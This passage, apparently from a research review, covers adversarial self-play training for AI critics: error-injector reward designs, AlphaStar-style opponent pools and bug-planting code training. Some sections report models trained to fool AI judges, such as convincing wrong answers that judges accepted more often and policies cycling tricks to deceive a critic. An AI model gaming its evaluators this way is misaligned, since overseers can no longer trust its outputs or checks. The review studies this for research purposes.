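The frozen injector was nearly as useful at first, but a second round of training with it made the critic much worse. This decline resembles the drop in SPC and makes Chen and colleagues' explanation more believable. The comparison also shows that further training doesn't have to hurt a critic if the injector improves with it. Still, a frozen injector's errors are repetitive as well as easy, and either property could have caused the decline. Yang and colleagues also used a different reward from SPC's, which is zero for errors that the critic never catches, and ran this comparison on a single 4B model.

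*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) provides some indirect support. Juneja and colleagues trained 8B models on a nearly identical game and measured how well the resulting critic guided other models through maths problems. Replacing the injector with a 13B model helped more than replacing the critic with one, as you'd expect if the injector is limiting progress. But the 13B model came from the older Llama 2 family and the 8B model from Llama 3.1, so size was not the only difference.

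Their reward may also help a weak injector catch up. A valid error that the critic catches earns 0, and an altered step that is still correct earns −1, so the injector can learn to make valid errors even while the critic catches all of them. In SPC both outcomes earn −1, so an injector that never fools the critic gets no training signal favoring valid errors.

### Did the injector improve?

Chen and colleagues tested all three injectors against frozen copies of Critic-0 and Critic-1. The last column below is the share of valid attempts multiplied by the share of valid errors that Critic-0 missed.

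| Injector | Valid attempts | Missed by Critic-0 | Missed by Critic-1 | Valid and missed by Critic-0, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaky-0 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Sneaky-1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Sneaky-2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The last column matters most for the injector's training because it counts the attempts that earn a reward. By this measure, the injector more than doubled its success against Critic-0, although nine in ten attempts still failed.

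The first round made the errors harder for Critic-0 to catch, but the second did not. Critic-0 missed Sneaky-2's valid errors slightly less often than Sneaky-1's, even though all the games used to train Sneaky-2 were against Critic-0. Sneaky-2's overall gain came from producing more valid errors. The lower miss rate may partly be a selection effect, because the extra errors that pass the validity test could be easier to catch. Critic-1's miss rate rose in both rounds, but by less than three points in total.

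In the same table, Critic-0 caught 67.5% of Sneaky-1's valid errors and Critic-1 caught 86.8%, although Critic-1 had trained only on errors from Sneaky-0. So its training carried over to a stronger injector. However, this test contains only errors, so a critic can score better just by calling more steps wrong.

These numbers don't show what the errors look like. Juneja and colleagues give an example from their own game, about a die whose faces change after the first roll. Early in training, the injector miscounted the odd numbers on the die. Much later, it correctly calculated the chance of rolling a 2 for each of the two possible first results, then averaged the two chances equally to get 1/4. The first results aren't equally likely, and weighting them properly gives 2/9. A curriculum needs this kind of progression, but this is a single example that the researchers chose.

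### Higher averages, but not always more errors caught

Chen and colleagues report steady improvement on three sets of human-labelled steps, and the averages support this. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, from 71.0% to 72.8% to 75.8% on steps held out from PRM800K, and from 54.9% to 58.8% to 60.5% on DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models. Each test has equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so guessing would score 50%.

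For the last two tests, the paper also gives separate results for correct steps that the critic accepted and errors that it caught.

| Critic | PRM800K, correct steps accepted | PRM800K, errors caught | DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | DeltaBench, errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-0 | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Critic-1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| Critic-2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

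On DeltaBench, the critic became worse at catching errors. Critic-0 caught about 490 of the 771 incorrect steps, and Critic-2 caught about 410. The average rose only because the critic accepted many more correct steps. Fewer false alarms are valuable, since a critic that rejects half of all correct steps is hard to use, but they aren't what people usually expect from training against subtler errors.

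On PRM800K, Critic-1 caught far more errors than Critic-0 but also rejected more correct steps. This suggests that its success against the injectors came partly from reporting errors more readily. Critic-2 was more balanced. It caught 2.7 points more errors than Critic-0 and accepted 7 points more correct steps, so most of the improvement was again a reduction in false alarms.

Strangely, the same training in round 1 made the critic more likely to flag steps as wrong in PRM800K and less likely to in DeltaBench. The solutions in the game were short, like those in PRM800K, and the long solutions in DeltaBench may be different enough that what the critic learned about which steps to flag doesn't carry over.

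The 77.7% on ProcessBench also can't be compared with published results on the benchmark's normal task. Chen and colleagues show the critic one step at a time and ask whether that step is correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the normal task as finding the first error in a complete solution or concluding that there is none, with a score that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

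Beating GPT-4o, which scored 70.1% on the one-step version, is also less impressive than it was in 2025. In a test on artificial logic-style solutions, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o classified 48% of steps correctly, GPT-5 87% and Gemini 3.1 94%. The distilled R1 model that drafted the critic's first examples is a more telling comparison. It scored 75.2%, well above Critic-0, so much of the gain in round 1 brought the critic up to its teacher's level. Critic-2 finished 2.5 points above that teacher.

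Chen and colleagues also used the finished critic to check solutions as other models wrote them, with up to five retries for a rejected step. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 47.0% to 54.5%. The critic clearly helps, but without the same test for Critic-0 we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the self-play game.

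### How much two rounds can show

The first round is good evidence that a game against an injector can improve a critic. The six-point gain on ProcessBench is far more than chance would produce on 3,400 steps, and training on pairs from the critic's own attempts worked better than training on unpaired attempts. But no run used a fixed set of errors for comparison, and the errors in round 1 came from an injector that hadn't yet learned from the game.

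An improving injector could have made a difference only in the second round, where the gain was just 0.9 points. Each score has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Critic-2 also had about twice as much game data as Critic-1 (13,200 examples versus 6,400). More games between Sneaky-0 and Critic-0 might have helped just as much, but Chen and colleagues don't report that control.

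The successful version also never completes the loop the method is meant to create. Sneaky-1 learned from games against Critic-0, then played Critic-0 again, and the resulting data trained a fresh copy of Critic-0 to become Critic-2, so Critic-1 contributed nothing to it. Kirchner and colleagues also restarted their models, but their injector always attacked the newest critic. In SPC, an improved injector played an improved critic only in the games that made the critic worse.

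## Choosing which past opponents to train against

Chen and colleagues went back to an older critic only after the newest pairing had failed. A developer who saves every earlier version of a model can instead decide in advance how often to train against each one. The best-known rules for this come from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its selection rules are still used and need little change to work for a critic.

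Strategies in StarCraft can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the team kept saving frozen copies of its agents as they trained. These copies formed an opponent pool called the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

### Three ways to pick an opponent

In plain self-play, the learner always faces the latest opponent. The two stay close in strength, so the learner improves quickly, but it can also cycle through the same strategies, as Cartlidge and Bullock's players did.

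Fictitious self-play draws opponents uniformly from all earlier versions. If rock, paper and scissors are equally common in the pool, no move has an advantage, so training doesn't push the learner from one move to the next. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of strategies converges to an equilibrium, provided each new version is the best possible response to the mixture so far. Kirchner and colleagues' equal mixture of past provers is close to this rule. But with uniform sampling, the learner plays many games against opponents it already beats almost every time.

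Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) also draws from the pool, but it first estimates the learner's probability *x* of beating each opponent. A function of *x* gives each opponent a weight, and an opponent's share of the games is its weight divided by the total. For a critic facing stored injectors, *x* is the catch rate. Vinyals and colleagues used two functions:

- (1 − *x*)^*p* favours the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger *p* concentrates training on them more strongly.
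- *x*(1 − *x*) favours opponents near the learner's own level. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero for opponents that the learner always or never beats.

AlphaStar used the first function by default because an average can hide a serious weakness. A critic with twenty stored injectors could miss every error from one of them and still catch 95% of errors on average. Uniform sampling would give that injector only a twentieth of the training. The second function was for agents that were losing too often to learn much from the hardest opponents.

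### Three stored injectors

Suppose a critic catches 95% of the errors from one stored injector, 70% from another and 30% from a third. If each injector is weighted by *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of its errors caught, the weights are 0.0475, 0.21 and 0.21. The first injector then gets about 10% of training (0.0475 / 0.4675). The table compares this split with equal shares and with weighting by (1 − *x*)².

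| | Equal shares | *x*(1 − *x*) | (1 − *x*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector caught 95% of the time | 33% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Injector caught 70% of the time | 33% | 45% | 15% |
| Injector caught 30% of the time | 33% | 45% | 84% |
| Groups of four attempts with both a catch and a miss | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| The same, after adding an injector the critic never catches | 42% | 69% | 28% |

The last two rows show how much of the training avoids silent groups, assuming that all errors from one injector are equally hard. With these three injectors, (1 − *x*)² does slightly better than *x*(1 − *x*), because even the hardest errors can be caught.

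This changes if the pool gains a fourth injector whose errors the critic never catches. Under (1 − *x*)², the critic does 63% of its training against that injector and learns nothing from it, while under *x*(1 − *x*) it never trains against it.

Mislabelled examples are worse, because the critic does learn from them. When the validity check accepts a correct step as an error, a good critic's approval counts as a miss. The low catch rate then gives the step a high weight, and training pushes the critic to reject correct work. If the fourth injector's "errors" were all correct steps and the critic flagged 10% of them, they would take up 58% of training under (1 − *x*)² and 16% under *x*(1 − *x*).

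The second weighting therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. As the critic learns to flag these steps, their apparent catch rate moves towards 50%, and their share under *x*(1 − *x*) rises to about 35% if the other catch rates stay the same. A pool also keeps such mistakes until their examples are removed, whereas training only on the latest injector's errors replaces them each round.

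An injector's average catch rate can also be misleading. If the critic always catches half of the injector's errors and never catches the other half, *x* is 50% and the injector gets the highest possible weight under *x*(1 − *x*), although no group provides a training signal. Calculating a weight for each error would be safer. This is easier for a critic than it was for AlphaStar, because a planted error doesn't respond to what the critic does. A developer can store the flawed solutions and measure the catch rate on each. However, a critic that sees the same solutions repeatedly may memorise them, which is a reason to keep the old injectors and have them write new errors.

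### What the league's own comparison found

Vinyals and colleagues compared the selection rules in a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's three races. They measured strength with Elo ratings calculated from games against a separate set of test agents. They measured forgetting as each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
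|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a much stronger agent than either rule that used only past opponents, but the agent forgot more. Mixing self-play with past opponents raised the agent's rating by only 21 points, so the two agents would be almost evenly matched, but it raised the lowest win rate from 46% to 71%. In this experiment, most of the agent's strength came from playing the current opponent, and playing past opponents mainly prevented forgetting. A critic trained only on old errors might likewise fall behind the newest injector.

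In the full system, the main agents played 35% of their games against current agents and 50% against the whole pool under PFSP. They played the other 15% against earlier main agents they could no longer beat and past opponents called main exploiters, or in self-play if there were no such opponents.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents. Its league also included exploiters, which were agents trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The system periodically reset both kinds to their starting point so that they would find new strategies. In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

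These gains are far larger than the 21 points from mixing in past opponents, although training extra agents takes more computation. They suggest the quality of the opponents in the pool can matter more than the formula for choosing among them. Kirchner and colleagues trained similar attackers against each frozen critic, but only to test it. A developer could add the errors those attackers find to the next critic's training data.

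### Later results from games

Recent game-playing work still uses PFSP, often with a large share of current opponents. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, the agent plays its current self 80% of the time and otherwise plays saved copies, drawn with the weighting (1 − *x*)^½. This weighting would give the three injectors above shares of about 14%, 34% and 52%, a much more even split than (1 − *x*)² gives.

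Training against a pool of past opponents doesn't always help. In the card game studied in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents that trained against their current selves did better than agents that trained against saved copies, by 90.1% to 88.7% in one test and 64.8% to 61.6% in another. The paper attributes this to older copies adding variety but putting less pressure on the learner to adapt.

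PFSP can also neglect opponents that help prepare an agent for players outside training. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which covers another card game, the pool held both fixed opponents and saved copies of the agent. As copies accumulated, PFSP spent most of the agent's games on them. Setting a minimum share of games for the fixed opponents helped against language-model players not used in training, which scored 7.3% against agents trained with the minimum and 14.8% against agents trained without it. But when all the trained agents played each other, those trained with the minimum did worse, with an average rank of 17.7 out of 20, compared with 14.0 for those trained without it. The exact differences are uncertain because only three runs used the minimum and five did not.

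For a critic, the fixed opponents would be real mistakes made by people and models. If planted errors are harder to catch, a rule that favours errors with low catch rates will gradually push the real mistakes out of training unless they have a guaranteed share.

### Pools in language-model training

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) comes closest to testing a pool of past opponents with language models. One model plays two roles. As the policy, it is trained to give answers that pass for an expert's. As the critic, it is shown an expert's answer and the policy's, and is trained to tell which is which. Half of the critic's examples come from the current policy and half from a store of all its past answers.

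Without the store, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the critic, and the critic's reward began to oscillate after about 300 training steps. The policy's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% for the full method. This was narrowly the largest drop among the five components that Cai and colleagues removed one at a time. It left the method no better than training the model to copy the experts' answers, which gave 35.7%.

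This is good evidence that a language-model critic can show the cycling seen in games, and that old examples can reduce it. It is less direct evidence about planted errors, because the policy was imitating experts and the accuracy figures are for the policy, not the critic. The model was also small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and the reported margins of error don't cover differences between training runs.

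In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of store. One model writes programs and another writes tests to expose their faults. For each programming problem, a "Mistake Book" keeps the tests that earlier programs failed. Without it, the program writer's score on the HumanEval+ coding benchmark fell from 72.69% to 69.66%, and the test writer's score fell from 7.14 to 6.99.

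Removing the Mistake Book changes what both models are rewarded for, as well as which tests they encounter, so some of that drop may have nothing to do with remembering old failures. When the book has tests for a problem, they determine half of the program writer's reward. The test writer's reward also depends on whether its new tests are harder than the stored ones.

The Mistake Book also discards a test once the current programs pass it. Wang and colleagues say the book prevents forgetting, but it can't detect when the model starts failing a discarded test again. AlphaStar handled this better by keeping its old players and continually updating the agent's estimated win rate against each one. The agent played almost no games against an opponent it had mastered, but played more if it started losing to that opponent.

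In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past opponents. They had GPT-4.1 mini write and modify small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. In each round, the system searched for a program that could beat the winners of the last *K* rounds. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the experiment tests the choice of opponents separately from model training.

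Increasing the length of the opponent history, *K*, from 1 to 10 reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners by 77%. But the programs became better against unfamiliar human-written opponents over the rounds at every value of *K*, including 1. They may have improved even with *K* = 1 because each search started from all the earlier winners, so old strategies were still available as material for new programs.

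Other systems also draw on pools of past outputs, failures or models. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Right in the Right Way*, 2026) train a model to tell human-written outputs from generated ones, taking half of the generated examples from recent outputs and half from a uniform sample of all earlier ones. In safety training, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Be Your Own Red Teamer*, 2026) replay past failures, favouring those with the lowest rewards and those the model has seldom revisited. They drop failures once the model handles them well. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) found that training against a single defender often narrowed an attacker's strategies, while training against many defenders, including past models, kept them varied.

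### The comparison nobody has made for critics

No study appears to have compared training a critic against a pool of past injectors with training it against only the latest one. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee ran a version that used only the newest round. Their ways of weighting past rounds also can't be compared, because the two studies used different models and rewards.

A fair test would train copies of the same critic on equal numbers of examples. One copy would train only on the latest injector's errors, another on an equal mixture from all rounds, and a third on a mixture weighted by *x*(1 − *x*). The test would then measure each critic on errors from the old injectors, errors from new attackers trained to fool it, and natural mistakes by people and models. All three measurements are necessary because in *Alpha-Kitten*, the agents that did best against outside players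 were among the weakest against other trained agents.

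## Hide and Seek: rewarding errors without a limit on difficulty

The critics in the earlier experiments judged work without knowing the right answer. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) give their critic the answer and ask it to explain what went wrong, so that another model can correct the solution. The injector's reward increases with the difficulty of diagnosing and correcting its errors, with no upper limit on difficulty. Other models often failed to correct these errors, and the critic's explanations helped them a lot. But Zou and colleagues tested the critic only on errors from their own injector.

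### One model in two roles

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, serves as both the injector and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. It trained for 600 steps on maths problems from three collections: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competitions) and NuminaMath-TIR. A separate correction model stays fixed. For each problem, training goes as follows.

1. The injector writes eight solutions, trying to reach a wrong answer without making the mistake obvious.
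2. The critic gets each solution together with the reference answer and writes a diagnosis.
3. The correction model gets the solution and the diagnosis, but not the problem, and writes a corrected solution.
4. The injector learns from its eight rewards through GRPO.
5. The critic writes eight new diagnoses of the solution that earned the injector the most. The correction model tries to use each one, and the critic learns from the results.

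A wrong final answer counts as a valid error, as in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. The injector had trouble producing subtle errors at first, so the researchers penalized it less than the critic for moving away from the starting model.

### A reward inside a reward

Every reward in the game comes from one formula, which combines a main goal with a secondary one:

R(main, secondary) = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

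Fully meeting the main goal is worth 0.6, and the secondary goal can add at most 0.4. If the main goal fails completely, the reward is at most 0.05 but never zero, so the secondary goal can still make a small difference.

Zou and colleagues feed the result of one such calculation into the next. The critic's main goal is to classify correctly whether the solution is wrong, and its secondary goal is a successful correction. The injector's main goal is to produce a wrong answer in the right format and of reasonable length. Its secondary goal is for the critic and the correction model to fail.

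Suppose the injector's solution to the shirt problem ends at $40. If the critic recognises the error and the correction model reaches $39.60, the critic gets 1. The injector's secondary score is then R(0, 0) = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and its reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03, or about 0.61. If the critic instead approves the solution and the correction fails, the critic gets 0.03. The injector's secondary score rises to R(0.97, 1) = 0.97, and its reward rises to about 0.99.

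| Injector's answer | Critic | Correction | Injector's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | recognises the error | succeeds | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | recognises the error | fails | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | misses the error | succeeds | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | misses the error | fails | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Right | either | either | at most 0.05 | 0.03 to 1.00 |

Any wrong answer in the right format gets over ten times the reward of a right one, so the injector has a strong incentive to make errors before it learns to make subtle ones. But GRPO compares the eight solutions only with each other, so once all of them are wrong, the 0.61 guaranteed to each cancels out. If the critic and the correction model deal with six errors and fail completely on the other two, the eight advantages are the same as under a plain win-or-lose reward.

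As in the win-or-lose game, the injector gets the most reward when nobody catches or corrects its errors, and nothing keeps the difficulty at an intermediate level. One small change that would set a limit is Yang and colleagues' rule, which gives the injector no reward for an error the critic never catches.

Step 5 raises the difficulty further. If one of the eight errors is impossible to correct whatever the critic writes, the solution containing it will tend to score near the top, and the critic will often train on it. If the critic recognises the error in all eight diagnoses but every correction fails, each diagnosis earns 0.6, and the critic learns nothing from them unless they differ in format or length.

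Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, where one model also plays both roles in a similar game. The injector replaces a short stretch of a correct solution with a misleading one. It earns 1 if the model then reaches a wrong answer and 0 if the model recovers. The model isn't given the right answer when it tries to recover, and early in training it almost never succeeded, so the researchers added examples of repairs for it to imitate.

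The errors in Hide and Seek didn't get that hard for the critic. With the trained critic's diagnoses, Qwen3-4B could still correct 66% of them. The injector may have needed more than 600 steps to make errors the critic couldn't diagnose, but the critic's access to the right answer probably helped it keep up too.

### What the reference answer changes

A critic that can compare a solution's final answer with the right one should nearly always detect when the solution is wrong, so the two cases in the table where it misses the error should become rare. The injector's remaining rewards are 0.61 if the error gets corrected and 0.76 if it doesn't, so it mostly learns to make errors that are hard to explain or repair, but not necessarily hard to notice.

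The critic could also take a shortcut by writing the reference answer into its diagnosis for the correction model to copy. The game's format rules may forbid this, but the published results don't separate copied answers from reasoned corrections. Given the trained critic's diagnoses, all five models tested, which ranged from 4 billion to 685 billion parameters, corrected between 80% and 83% of the GSM8K errors. Copying would produce similar rates across model sizes, though a very clear explanation might too.

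In ordinary use, nobody can give the critic the correct answer. Zhou (2026) measured how badly a judge can do without it in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B to write GSM8K answers that a judge would accept, and used the same model as the judge. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before this training and 91% after it. Only about 20% of the answers were right both before and after, because Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning.

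When the judge had to write its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers. A critic might therefore supply its own reference answer, but only for problems it can solve. In Zhou's coding tests, the same step made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

### A trained opponent against a fixed one

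To test whether the game made the errors subtler, Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as an injector in two other ways. One version had no adversary and was rewarded only for being wrong. The other also had to score well with a fixed rater, a model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained on millions of preference pairs. Five models then tried to diagnose and correct each injector's errors on 94 NuminaMath-TIR problems.

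| Injector's opponent | Errors left uncorrected | Errors of a trivial type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | nearly half |
| Fixed rater | 38.5% | at least 94.6% |
| Critic in the game | 56.2% | 7.4% |

Zou and colleagues count two types of error as trivial. In one, the reasoning is right and only the final answer is wrong, as if the shirt solution worked out $39.60 and then gave $40. In the other, the solution contains a blatant mistake or a hint that gives the mistake away. Nearly all the errors the injector made for the fixed rater were of the second type. The researchers think the rater tended to favour solutions that admit their mistake or start out right and then go wrong. Since the rater never learned, the injector could keep using the same kind of error.

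But the trivial types don't fully explain the ranking. The five models left more of the errors made for the rater uncorrected than of the errors made without an adversary, even though almost all of the first group were trivial, compared with only about half of the second.

The two setups also differ in more than whether the opponent learns. The injector in the game gets more reward when a correction fails, which is what the test measures, while the injector trained against the fixed rater was rewarded for high scores. The game's critic also sees the reference answer. A run with the same reward and an untrained, frozen critic would show how much the critic's learning contributed, but the researchers don't report one. They present the fixed rater as Kirchner and colleagues' method, but that method trains a new critic every round, so the result doesn't show that Hide and Seek beats it.

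Zhou's experiments suggest that a fixed opponent can also lead a model to make convincing errors. In one, the model trained against a fixed panel of three judges from different model families, and all three had to accept an answer. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a larger judge not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. In Zhou's main experiment, the wrong answers that were accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with the mistake in the arithmetic.

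Zhou's judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, while the Skywork rater scores answers more generally. The kind of fixed opponent may therefore matter a lot, and one rater's failure is weak evidence about how others would perform.

### How much the diagnoses helped

To test the critic, Zou and colleagues had each of the five models correct the game's errors twice, once with its own diagnosis and once with the trained critic's. The table gives the share of errors corrected, averaged over the three collections.

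| Model making the correction | With its own diagnosis | With the trained critic's | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 66.2% | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 66.0% | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.8% | 65.8% | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.2% | 70.0% | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 67.0% | 31.4 |

These are large gains for a critic with only 4 billion parameters, although they were smaller on the MATH problems, at 12 to 19 points. The abstract describes them as higher accuracy than baselines like GPT-4o, but they measure how many errors a model corrected, not how many it caught.

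GPT-4o also compared the diagnoses directly on the 94 NuminaMath-TIR problems. Across all five models, it preferred the trained critic's diagnosis in 108 cases and the model's own in 24, and it called the other 338 ties. The researchers say these tests show whether the diagnoses help people find errors, but no people took part.

If the untrained models wrote their diagnoses without the reference answer, some of the gain comes from having the answer and not from training. The models' results with their own diagnoses are also strangely low. Qwen3-4B corrected 44.5% of the GSM8K errors this way, while Zhou found that it solves about 93% of GSM8K problems from scratch. It would probably have done much better by ignoring the flawed solution and starting over. But the correction model doesn't see the problem in training, and if the tests worked the same way, it couldn't have started over.

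A correction may also fail because the problem was hard, not because the error was subtle. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by planting errors only in problems the model already solves reliably, but Zou and colleagues describe no such filter.

### What the tests leave out

All the errors in these tests came from the injector that the critic trained against, and the two roles share one set of weights. The critic may have learned patterns specific to this injector, and only a test on independently collected errors would show whether it can find other errors too. The tests also contain no correct solutions, so they don't measure how often the critic would flag a correct solution as wrong.

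Juneja and colleagues guard against both problems in their game. Half of their critic's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and past injectors. They also checked the critic against steps that people labelled. Even so, the critic repeatedly failed to flag solutions that apply a theorem where its conditions don't hold, possibly because the injector struggled to produce such errors. A reward for fooling the critic doesn't require the injector to cover every kind of mistake.

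The results also depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, was tested. Zou and colleagues picked the one whose errors were corrected least often. This favours the injector, because the most extreme of several noisy measurements is likely to be partly luck. It may also understate the critic's ability. The injector and critic share weights, so choosing the most deceptive injector also determined which critic was tested, and the critic may have been better at another point in training.

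Zou and colleagues don't report the critic's skill at successive points in training, and they ran no frozen-opponent test. The critic could have improved throughout, or learned nearly everything in the first hundred steps. We also can't tell whether the errors became harder gradually, as a curriculum requires.

The version published in March 2026 reports the same results as the 2025 preprint. It adds a link to a public collection of the game's errors and diagnoses, so other researchers can test critics that never trained against this injector.

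## Rewarding bugs that are fixed only some of the time

Zou and colleagues rewarded their injector most for errors that nobody could correct, whereas Wei and colleagues penalize theirs for such errors in Self-play SWE-RL. This system plants and repairs bugs in real code repositories, and its reward favours bugs that the fixer repairs in roughly a quarter of its attempts. Training made the fixer much better at resolving real software issues, but training worked almost as well when the reward ignored the fix rate.

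### From a working repository to a planted bug

One model with 32 billion parameters plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. It is a version of Meta's Code World Model saved before reinforcement learning. For each task, it gets a repository with the required software installed, but no instructions for running the tests.

The injector explores the repository, finds tests that pass and writes a script to run them. It then changes the code so that some of these tests fail. Finally, it deletes or weakens tests that would catch the bug, which imitates a bug that developers missed. The fixer receives the reverse of this edit as a set of new test requirements that the code doesn't yet meet.

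To stop the fixer from cheating, the system erases the repository's version history, where the fixer could look up the original code, and restores the original tests before checking a repair. The fixer usually gets eight attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

The system can turn a failed repair into a new bug by asking the fixer to start again from the resulting code, which contains both the planted bug and the fixer's own mistakes. Wei and colleagues added these second-order bugs because many of the injector's bugs are deletions, which the fixer can mostly repair by rewriting the missing code. Failed repairs instead contain the kind of mistake a developer makes while trying to write correct code. The system doesn't build third-order bugs because they would be more likely to duplicate existing ones.

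### How the reward sets a difficulty target

The injector's reward depends on the fix rate *s*:

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
- −0.8 if the fixer succeeds in all of its attempts or in none
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

When the fixer makes eight attempts at a bug, the injector receives a reward of 0.775 if one attempt succeeds and −0.575 if seven do. The fixer receives +1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failed one, so it scores higher on easier bugs, while the injector scores higher on harder ones, up to a point.

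The injector needs to keep the fix rate some margin above zero, because eight attempts are too few to distinguish a nearly impossible bug from an impossible one. If the fixer has a 5% chance of repairing a bug, it will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, and the injector will then get the penalty.

The size of this margin follows from the reward. Suppose the fixer has a true chance *p* of repairing a valid bug and makes *G* attempts. The observed fix rate is *p* on average, so the formula 1 − 1.8*s* would give an average reward of 1 − 1.8*p*. This formula already gives the right penalty when every attempt succeeds, because 1 − 1.8 is −0.8. When every attempt fails, however, it would give 1 instead of −0.8. Correcting this means subtracting 1.8 times the probability that all attempts fail, which is (1 − *p*)^*G*. The expected reward is therefore

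1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)^*G*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − *p*)^(*G* − 1) = 1/*G*, so the difficulty target is

*p* = 1 − *G*^(−1/(*G* − 1)).

This closed form follows from the published reward but doesn't appear in the paper. Wei and colleagues plot the expected reward for eight attempts and read the target off the graph as "around 0.2", while the formula gives 0.26.

| Attempts per bug | Difficulty target | Groups with both a success and a failure at the target |
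|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 82% |
| 8 | 26% | 91% |
| 16 | 17% | 95% |

At the target, few groups are silent, so bugs of this difficulty should be useful to the fixer. The factor of 1.8 cancels out of the formula, so the size of the penalty for unhelpful bugs doesn't affect the target. It only affects how much worse an invalid bug is than a valid one that teaches nothing.

The number of attempts matters much more. A developer who increases it to measure fix rates more accurately also rewards the injector for harder bugs. With 64 attempts, the target fix rate falls to about 6%, and it approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. The target is always zero in the win-or-lose game, where the expected reward is 1 − 2*p*. Wei and colleagues warn that a strong enough injector could reach even a suitable target without teaching the fixer anything.

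### Targets in other systems

Wei and colleagues adapted their reward from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which one model sets itself small coding puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, and solves them. The reward for a puzzle is 1 minus the model's success rate, or 0 if the model always or never solves it. Multiplying this reward by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 gives the reward for a valid bug in Self-play SWE-RL, so for a given number of attempts, both rewards are highest at the same success rate.

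Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train one model to write maths questions and another to answer them, aiming for questions that the second model gets right half the time. Since the questions have no known answers, the second model answers each one ten times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. If a share *a* of the answers match it, the question's reward is 1 − 2|*a* − ½|, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The reward is symmetrical around one half, so the number of attempts doesn't shift the target.

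The table compares the rewards before any penalty for repetition. For Huang and colleagues, the percentages are rates of agreement.

| Reward | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Target with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-or-lose (average) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0% |
| Wei and colleagues | −0.8 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.8 | 26% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 26% |
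| Huang and colleagues | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

Agreement among answers is a risky substitute for correctness, because answers can split evenly when a question is either hard or ambiguous. Huang and colleagues measured both difficulty and label quality over three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. A solver frozen after the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, so the questions got harder. Meanwhile, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. Planted bugs mostly avoid this problem because tests check whether a repair works.

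### Gains on real software issues

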